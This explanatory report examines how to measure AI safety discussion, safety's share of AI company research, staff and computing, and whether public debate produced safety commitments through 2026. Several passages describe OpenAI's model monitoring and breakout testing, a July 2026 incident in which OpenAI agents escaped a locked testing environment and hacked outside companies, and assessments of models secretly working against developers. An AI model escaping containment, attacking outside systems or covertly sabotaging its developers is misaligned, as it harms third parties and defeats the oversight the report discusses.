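The statement that AI researchers and executives signed on 30 May 2023 is a good test for search phrases, because almost anyone would count it as public discussion of AI safety. Its opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", include none of the phrases "AI safety", "AI risk" or "existential risk". A search for "AI safety" would find many articles about the statement, but only because the Center for AI Safety published it. A search for "existential risk" would find only the articles in which the journalist used that term.

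Each phrase also brings in its own unrelated material:

| Phrase | What it finds besides catastrophic risk | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | Child protection, product safety, names of institutes | Warnings that use words such as "extinction" or "control" |
| "AI risk" | Business, legal and financial risks | Reports of specific harms that never use the word "risk" |
| "existential risk" | Articles on climate or pandemics that mention AI in passing | Cyberattacks, weapons misuse and most everyday failures |

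"AI safety" has the widest range of meanings. When New Mexico sued xAI over sexual images of children made with its chatbot Grok, the OECD filed the case under the principle of safety. A newspaper would also describe a driverless car's failure to brake as a safety problem. Both are real safety problems, but a rise in articles like these is little evidence that people are paying more attention to AI systems that escape human control.

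Article totals depend partly on how broad the search is. Nerlich's search for "existential risk" found about 2,000 articles in all English-language news over 18 years. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) searched 105 news sites in six countries for dozens of AI-related keywords, kept the articles that discussed risks of any kind, and ended up with 12,385. The second collection is about six times as large despite covering far fewer outlets, though the two come from different databases and periods.

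Phrases can also go out of use. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, so later articles about its work could drop out of a count of "AI safety" even if they covered the same kind of test as before. Hostile mentions, by contrast, raise the count, as when US Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris and argued for less attention to the subject.

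### Peaks, declines and the change in official language

The clearest peak in talk of catastrophic risk came in spring 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the statement on extinction followed in May. According to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, 2023 was the first year in which newspaper articles about the apocalypse mentioned AI more often than nuclear war. Politicians also raised these warnings. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes a British MP who cited the open letter in a debate on data protection, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the extinction warning.

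The debate seems to have cooled in 2024. *Vibe shifts*, an investor's account of that year from Air Street Press, says arguments about existential risk had become much quieter, even though the same firm's annual survey of AI had its longest section yet on safety research. It attributes this partly to governments starting to test advanced models, predictions of dangerous capabilities not coming true, and companies needing to make money. It also considers AI agents too brittle for the most sophisticated kinds of misuse. That judgement now looks wrong, since by December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed cyberattacks on US government bodies by hackers using AI agents.

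No count of news articles on existential risk covers both 2023 and 2024, so the size of the fall in coverage between those years is unknown. Other kinds of discussion kept growing. Mentions of AI in legislatures rose in 2024, and the share of British companies' reports that mentioned AI risk tripled.

Governments' language changed more visibly. In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and models that copy themselves. At their 2025 summit, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity in which, by Kraus's count, the word "safety" never appears. (Stanford HAI's timeline lists a G7 declaration from the same summit as a commitment to coordinate on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with his count.) Britain hosted the international AI Safety Summit in 2023, and France renamed it the AI Action Summit when it hosted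 in 2025. The United States renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Kraus attributes much of this to the election of Donald Trump, whose administration saw AI rules as a threat to innovation and to competition with China, but points out that France had already joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. The French government wanted to protect its own AI company, Mistral. Governments were also becoming more interested in AI's military uses and in keeping up with the leading countries.

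A change in vocabulary does not always mean a change in policy. Kraus allows that the British institute's new name might be largely branding, although the institute also dropped its plans to study bias. The word "safety" almost disappeared from summit declarations in 2025, but state laws gave the subject more attention. That September, California passed a law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

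The events of 2026 may have reversed the trend in official language. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack in July, and in September Amodei appealed for slower progress. Several data series extend into 2026, but none is enough to confirm a new peak. Companies probably wrote most of the 339 annual reports in the British data before the summer. The parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied also run into 2026, but their study is about AI and work, not safety. The OECD's monitor runs through the autumn, but its remark about the falling share of incidents is undated and does not compare the months before and after July. Its daily entries would allow that comparison if someone also counted all other AI news from the same months.

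## How much of AI companies' own work is safety

Safety's share of AI companies' work is harder to measure than news coverage or speeches because most of that work is private. The few companies that build the most capable models publish only part of their research, and that part may not be typical. Safety's share could be rising at conferences while falling inside these companies, where it probably matters most, or the reverse. Outsiders have tried to estimate the share inside the companies from what they publish, whom they employ and how they use their computing power.

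### Safety's share of published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Google Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

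The share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke was most surprised by Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He concluded that people who judged only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The samples are too small to rank the three companies firmly. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for them overlap or nearly overlap. Anthropic averages about 17 posts a year and OpenAI about six. If about half of 17 posts in one year were about safety, a 90% interval based on that year alone would run from about 30% to 70%. Finke's intervals are narrower because the curves also use data from neighbouring years, but a handful of posts can still shift the curves.

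A more basic problem with the Anthropic figure, which a reader pointed out to Finke, is that it leaves out the many safety posts Anthropic puts only on a separate alignment site. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. Such an omission can make the safety share appear to fall when it hasn't. For example, if a company publishes 20 posts, 12 of them on safety, and later publishes 30, 18 of them on safety, the share is 60% both times. But if 8 of the later safety posts appear only on a separate site, counting the main site alone gives 10 safety posts out of 22, or 45%.

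Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams, such as the team for its coding tool Claude Code, might have become more vocal. The decline is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic publishes on its main website than of what its researchers work on.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that counts papers instead of blog posts. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as "safety and reliability" research, a broad category that includes bias, policy and problems with products already in use.

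| | Safety and reliability papers | All generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 383 | 2,540 | 15% |
| Six universities | 795 | 6,899 | 12% |
| Total | 1,178 | 9,439 | 12% |

Strauss and colleagues also weighted each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. With this weighting, they put the safety share at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

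The company figure mostly reflects Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which account for 969 and 369 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 126, or 8%, so either could have a very different safety share without changing the overall share much. The figure also combines more than five years of papers, so it doesn't show whether that share was rising.

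### How selective publication distorts the share

Companies have good reasons to publish safety research more freely than capability methods. Publishing a new way to detect deception improves a company's reputation, and the company loses little if rivals copy it, whereas publishing a cheaper way to train a better model gives away an advantage. Finke expected that outsiders would at least see successful capability results after about six months, but a reader replied that the leading companies rarely share research that would help improve frontier models.

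If companies publish a proportion $p_s$ of their safety work and $p_c$ of their capabilities work, then

$$\frac{\text{published safety}}{\text{published capabilities}} = \frac{\text{all safety}}{\text{all capabilities}} \times \frac{p_s}{p_c}$$

The published share is correct only if $p_s$ and $p_c$ are equal. Starting from the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found, and treating everything else as capabilities work, the true share could be any of these:

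| How readily companies publish safety work, compared with capabilities work | True safety share |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 28% |
| Equally | 16% |
| Twice as readily | 9% |
| Three times as readily | 6% |
| Five times as readily | 4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right, though the lower ones are more plausible for research on language models.

Unrelated scientific papers lower safety's share of published research. Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, and it can publish that work without helping its competitors. If it had 100 language-model projects, 10 of them on safety, and published 6 of the safety projects and 9 of the others, safety would make up 40% of its published language-model research. Adding 30 papers on biology and physics would lower the safety share of everything it published to 13%. This would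 be close to the true 10% only because the unrelated papers nearly offset the effect of publishing a larger fraction of the safety projects.

These errors affect the two studies differently. Finke's Google DeepMind figure includes the unrelated science. Strauss and colleagues kept only papers that mention terms such as "language model" or "transformer", which should remove most of it. Their 16% is therefore more likely to be too high for research on language models.

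Much safety work is never published. Chatbots, for example, rely on systems that filter harmful requests and answers, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid publishing on some risks, since research on the harm a product causes could be used in a lawsuit. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the university papers. Safety probably makes up a smaller share of research on language models than published papers suggest, but it could make up a larger share of all the work that goes into a product.

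Growing secrecy can also create a false trend. If a company always spends 10% of its effort on safety and publishes 60% of that work, but goes from publishing 40% of its capabilities work to publishing 10%, the safety share of its publications rises from 14% to 40%. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research to stay competitive. Such secrecy could partly explain the rising safety shares that Finke found at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Greater secrecy about capabilities would have raised Anthropic's share too, so it can't explain why that share fell.

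### Counting safety staff

Headcounts can include people whose safety research is never published. For a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (republished by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) used an estimate from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai because the companies declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, including 119 at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%.

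The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults. Some of them may not be employees. But a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online, as Olson acknowledges. If Glass.ai found only one in three safety staff, the true share would be about 10%.

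OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figures were too low, though none offered better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind also described safety as work done across the company.

This reply is partly convincing, especially since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Engineers have rebuilt the company's research systems to cut models off from the internet, and staff continually have strong models try to break out to find weaknesses. An engineer who builds these barriers may have "infrastructure" in their job title, so Glass.ai would probably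 not count them.

The reply is also impossible to check without numbers, because safety work spread across a company could add up to a great deal or very little. If 100 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they amount to 10 full-time equivalents. A search for safety job titles would miss all of them, while the company could truthfully say that 100 more people work on safety.

Safety's share of all employees can also mislead, because every new salesperson lowers it without reducing safety research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, meaning jobs that bring products to customers. Safety's share of researchers and engineers would be more informative, but Olson's column doesn't separate them from other staff.

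A single estimate from March 2026 also can't show growth, and neither can news about individual employees. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His resignation is evidence of how one senior researcher saw the company's priorities, but not of whether his team grew or shrank afterwards.

Even an accurate headcount may be a poor measure of effort. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, and that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of its prize-winning work on protein folding. Olson uses these examples to argue that companies get more public credit than their staffing justifies, but the examples also suggest that a small team can have a large effect.

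AI is also doing more of the work. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Still, if capabilities teams can hand over more of their work to AI than safety teams can, safety's share of total effort could fall while its share of staff stays the same. It could also rise if safety teams get more help from AI than capabilities teams do.

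### Two different figures of 20%

The best-known pledge of computing for safety came in 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised safety research 20% of the computing it had secured. Olson recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team within a year and that both leaders left. This makes it less likely that OpenAI kept the pledge, but it doesn't show how much computing the team had received by then.

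OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by 2023, which is a fixed amount and doesn't grow with later purchases. If OpenAI's computing has since grown tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, so safety's share could have fallen sharply even if the company had kept its promise in full.

Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the computing overhead of a new system that watches OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* presented this as companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment. The figure is the extra computing needed to monitor a model, relative to the computing needed to run it, and it varies a lot with the task. As the Xataka article itself explains,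 it is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more capable AI agents to investigate. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol when it trains them by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good results) or tests them with tools. It also monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model.

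If monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100, it makes up about 17% of the combined total. Its share of the whole company's computing depends on how much OpenAI monitors. If monitored work made up half of all computing before the new system, monitoring would take about 9% of the new total. That would still be a large share for safety, and none of it would appear in a count of papers or safety staff. But this computing is used to guard existing models, whereas the Superalignment pledge was for research on making future ones safe.

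An error of a few percentage points in one company's safety share could greatly change estimates of total safety funding. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $537 million on computing for safety in six months, more than the roughly $508 million that philanthropic funders gave to the whole field in 2025. If the share was 1%, it spent about $90 million.

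These shares also leave out the cost of delays. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company that postpones a product may lose more revenue than it spends on its safety team, but the delay doesn't increase its safety staff or computing.

### What companies would have to disclose

To make the safety share known, a company would have to publish:

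- the full-time equivalents among its researchers and engineers, and how many of them go to safety
- its computing, divided into safety research, monitoring and other safeguards, capabilities research and training, and service to customers
- its rule for classifying work that improves both safety and capabilities, such as training on human feedback, ideally with a separate total for that work
- the number of safety projects and capabilities projects it finished, and how many of each it published
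- the same figures for earlier years, under the same definitions

The time and computing figures would cover safety work in other teams, which companies say outside estimates miss. The publication figures would let researchers correct the shares they calculate from papers. Figures for earlier years matter most for the question of growth, because a single year's share can't show whether safety is catching up.

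Companies could report most of this as percentages, without telling competitors how many chips they own. Some already disclose a good deal to investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Reporting each year what share of its work goes to safety would help outsiders judge how it balances the two.

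Companies would be tempted to classify as much work as possible as safety, so someone independent would have to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess how well the protections work rather than how much OpenAI spends on them, but assessors with access to its offices and employees would be well placed to check staff records and computing logs too. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to data on how people use AI products, with accredited auditors seeing more than other researchers under confidentiality agreements. Similarly, auditors could check companies' detailed records while the public sees only the shares of work that go to safety.

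## Whether public discussion leads to useful safety work

Public discussion of AI safety can make AI systems safer only by changing what people do. A donor might pay for research, a student might choose a different career, a government might set up a testing institute, or a company might delay a model. Discussion can also backfire by drawing money and talent into AI development. There are examples of both, but it is hard to tell how much of either would have happened without the discussion.

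### How discussion might help

Discussion can raise money for lawmakers who support safety rules. In October 2025, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, American state legislators known for their AI safety bills, announced that they were running for Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that posts on LessWrong urged readers to donate, and that many commenters said they were giving each candidate the maximum of $7,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, which the article suggests the posts may partly explain. About 170 people giving the maximum could have supplied that amount, so even a small forum can matter to a campaign.

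Recruits can pressure companies. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He obviously stands to benefit from this account. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise the practice just to fit in.

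Discussion might also help rival companies act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each gains by competing, but all would be better off if everyone held back. A public letter can show a company that its rivals' employees also want to hold back. When more than 1,200 AI company employees signed such a letter in July 2026, thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it "noticeably increases my hope that we will manage to not die", partly because it showed how much support a letter like this could get.

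### How discussion might do harm

Some critics think warnings about AI's power advertise it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of existential risk in rich countries intensifies "capital investments into the digital economy" while people ignore existing suffering. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in generative AI, and this investment then made people more worried. Investment totals also fit the advertising theory poorly. Corporate AI investment was much lower in 2023, when talk of extinction peaked, than in 2021, although a total for all AI could hide a rise in generative AI.

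Discussion can also lead people to build the technology they fear. Elon Musk, who paid for most of the first big round of safety grants in July 2015, helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei has defended a similar choice at Anthropic, arguing that staying out of AI would mean giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. In thezvi's view, Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and this pushes other companies both to speed up and to adopt better practices.

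A third worry is distraction. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute. Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument appears in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, expects worries about children and jobs to overwhelm concern about the most advanced systems as AI becomes a bigger political issue. He concludes that safety advocates should make a deal with the industry before their position weakens. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim agrees that safety advocates' concerns will probably be drowned out, but thinks this makes allies in the wider movement against AI more valuable. If Leicht and Hashim are right, competition for attention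 could leave less room for AI safety in the narrow sense as public discussion of AI grows.

Statements can also replace action. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked, "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can gain from sounding responsible even if it changes nothing, so the best reply to Karpf would be a record of what companies did after they spoke.

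### *Superintelligence* and the first grants, 2014–2015

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that machines much smarter than people could be very hard to control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter's signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

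After the public letter, Musk promised FLI $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M to support research". Donors rarely say so plainly that a public letter prompted a gift. But Musk had already been warning about AI in 2014, so the letter may have affected the timing and recipient of his gift more than his concern about AI.

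Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later FLI page, puts the first round at $6.5 million. The money included $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. These were large sums for a field that had spent $1.75 million in 2014.

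The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended by early 2017. The papers count equally towards the total, but they vary a lot in how closely they relate to safety. "Safely Interruptible Agents", written with a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a way to stop AI systems from learning to resist interruption. Another describes a way to help AI systems plan further ahead by grouping similar situations together, which looks more like capabilities work.

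In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy tried to judge what the money had achieved. It considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, bringing the total to 13 of 37, or about a third. Open Philanthropy thought that eight projects by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, might well have gone ahead anyway, along with some of the six policy projects.

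Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth, and it was reviewing a programme it had helped to fund. Still, its account is more useful than the list of papers because it addresses what would have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy also reported growing concern about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

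Some effects were indirect. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's letter, and Russell recommended adding language like FLI's to one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The US military research agency DARPA also started a programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence that the letter or the grants led to it.

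Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped choose the projects. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy thought the process might have deepened his engagement with AI safety. If so, that may have mattered more than any of the 43 papers, for better or worse, because he went on to run both a large safety research programme and one of the companies racing to build more capable models.

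### The letters of 2023 and the safety institutes

The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training, which the leading companies did not take. The May 2023 statement on extinction proposed no particular action, so almost any later policy could seem like a response to it.

Governments responded mainly by creating institutions. In April, between the two letters, Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. That November, it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month. By February 2025, ten nations had joined an international network of such institutes, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

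The British institute has done useful technical work, since its successful attacks on models' safeguards give companies specific weaknesses to fix. The American institute partnered with the company Scale AI to develop tests, so that developers could have their models tested once and share the results with institutes abroad. But testing was voluntary, and Scale AI announced the partnership only months before the government changed the institute's name and remit.

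The letters' role in this is unclear. ChatGPT had been out for four months when the first letter appeared, and governments would have had to respond to ChatGPT in some way even without the letters. Britain also committed its £100 million before the statement on extinction. The letters probably had more influence on what kind of risk officials discussed. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. Without the warnings, Britain might have spent the same money on privacy, jobs or helping its own companies compete.

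### The 2026 letter, Amodei's essay and the commitments that followed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that they asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

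Amodei's first essay followed in September and went further, because he wanted companies to start slowing down. He proposed three steps. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes them in detail. The table compares the steps with what had happened by early December.

| Proposal | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic | Six METR researchers had this access, with some exclusions |
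| The same at other leading companies | OpenAI had agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Six companies had signed a White House accord that includes independent assessments |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media had attacked the proposal |

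Anthropic has carried out most of the first step. In October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have given up some of that control.

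Other evaluators working with Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI has done less than its chief executive promised. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman responded to Amodei's essay by saying OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and it plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information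 or Apollo can establish it independently.

The other agreements are narrower or less specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI says METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

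thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement "does not meet Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and must approve in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce sees. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest on terms that the assessors and OpenAI have published.

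Giving outside researchers access doesn't guarantee a good assessment. After the July attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on site for six days in total. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. A longer stay should help, but overseeing thousands of AI agents may also require better tools.

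The later steps have made much less progress. The White House accord commits companies to having outsiders check their safety controls, which is closer to Amodei's first proposal than to a limit on the rate of progress. It also isn't the international effort to develop pacing tools that the July signatories wanted. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied to the call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

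The discussion of 2026 has led to more than statements, but it is still well short of results. Six people with company laptops can now look for problems that outsiders used to miss. The usefulness of the commitment will depend on whether they find any and whether Anthropic then fixes them.

### Separating the discussion from the incidents

The July attack is a confounder that makes it hard to credit the letter or the essay with these changes. It gave people a reason to talk about safety and companies a reason to work on it.

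News coverage and safety work can rise together without the coverage causing the work, because serious incidents can cause both. Suppose every serious incident leads to 100 news articles and two new safeguards, and nobody who builds safeguards reads the news. A year with one incident will have 100 articles and two safeguards, and a year with five will have 500 articles and ten safeguards. The two counts are perfectly correlated even though the articles have no effect on the safeguards.

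The order of events in 2026 suggests that the attack prompted much of the safety work. Altman said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Axios reported this two days after the letter appeared. OpenAI also let in the three outside researchers before Amodei published his essay. By November it was under pressure from several sources, including a California lawsuit over what the state described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI linked its new assessments to the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

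Anthropic gave METR access a month after Amodei's essay, but this is weak evidence that public discussion changed the company's position. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the essay announced a decision that was largely his to make, and the company was keeping its own promise.

Altman's pledge is better evidence of influence because it responded directly to the essay and adopted Amodei's specific idea of giving evaluators employee-like access. An attack by AI agents is a reason to improve security, but it doesn't point to any particular remedy. The essay therefore probably affected the form of OpenAI's response, even if the attack and the lawsuits explain why OpenAI responded at all. That influence was limited, since the access OpenAI offered in November was narrower than what Altman had promised.

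A stronger test would compare similar incidents that received different amounts of attention. If companies made the same changes after the incidents that received little attention, that would suggest public discussion had little effect on those changes. The test would need a record of incidents that didn't depend on news coverage, such as the reports that some state laws now require from companies.

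### Experiments on whether existential risk distracts people

Experiments can avoid the confounding problem because researchers randomly assign who sees a message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online surveys run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

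Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

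The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group. An adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
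| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks without making them consistently less worried about immediate ones. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes. In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. This is the distraction critics predict, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and asked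 each person to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random. The results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but they can't exclude a small one.

The study's results are much weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A participant can raise both ratings, but a legislature that spends a week on extinction has one less week for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, similarly notes that the study leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The participants also read a few headlines only once, so the study doesn't measure the effect of years of coverage.

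The experiments also measure concern, which may not lead to any safety work. Someone whose concern rises from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale hasn't necessarily donated, changed jobs or voted differently.

### Tracking people after training programmes

Working in AI safety is a step closer to useful work than having an opinion about it. Training programmes teach research skills to people who have become interested in the subject, often through books or online discussion. Organisers can later count how many participants found jobs in the field, but some may have found those jobs without the programme.

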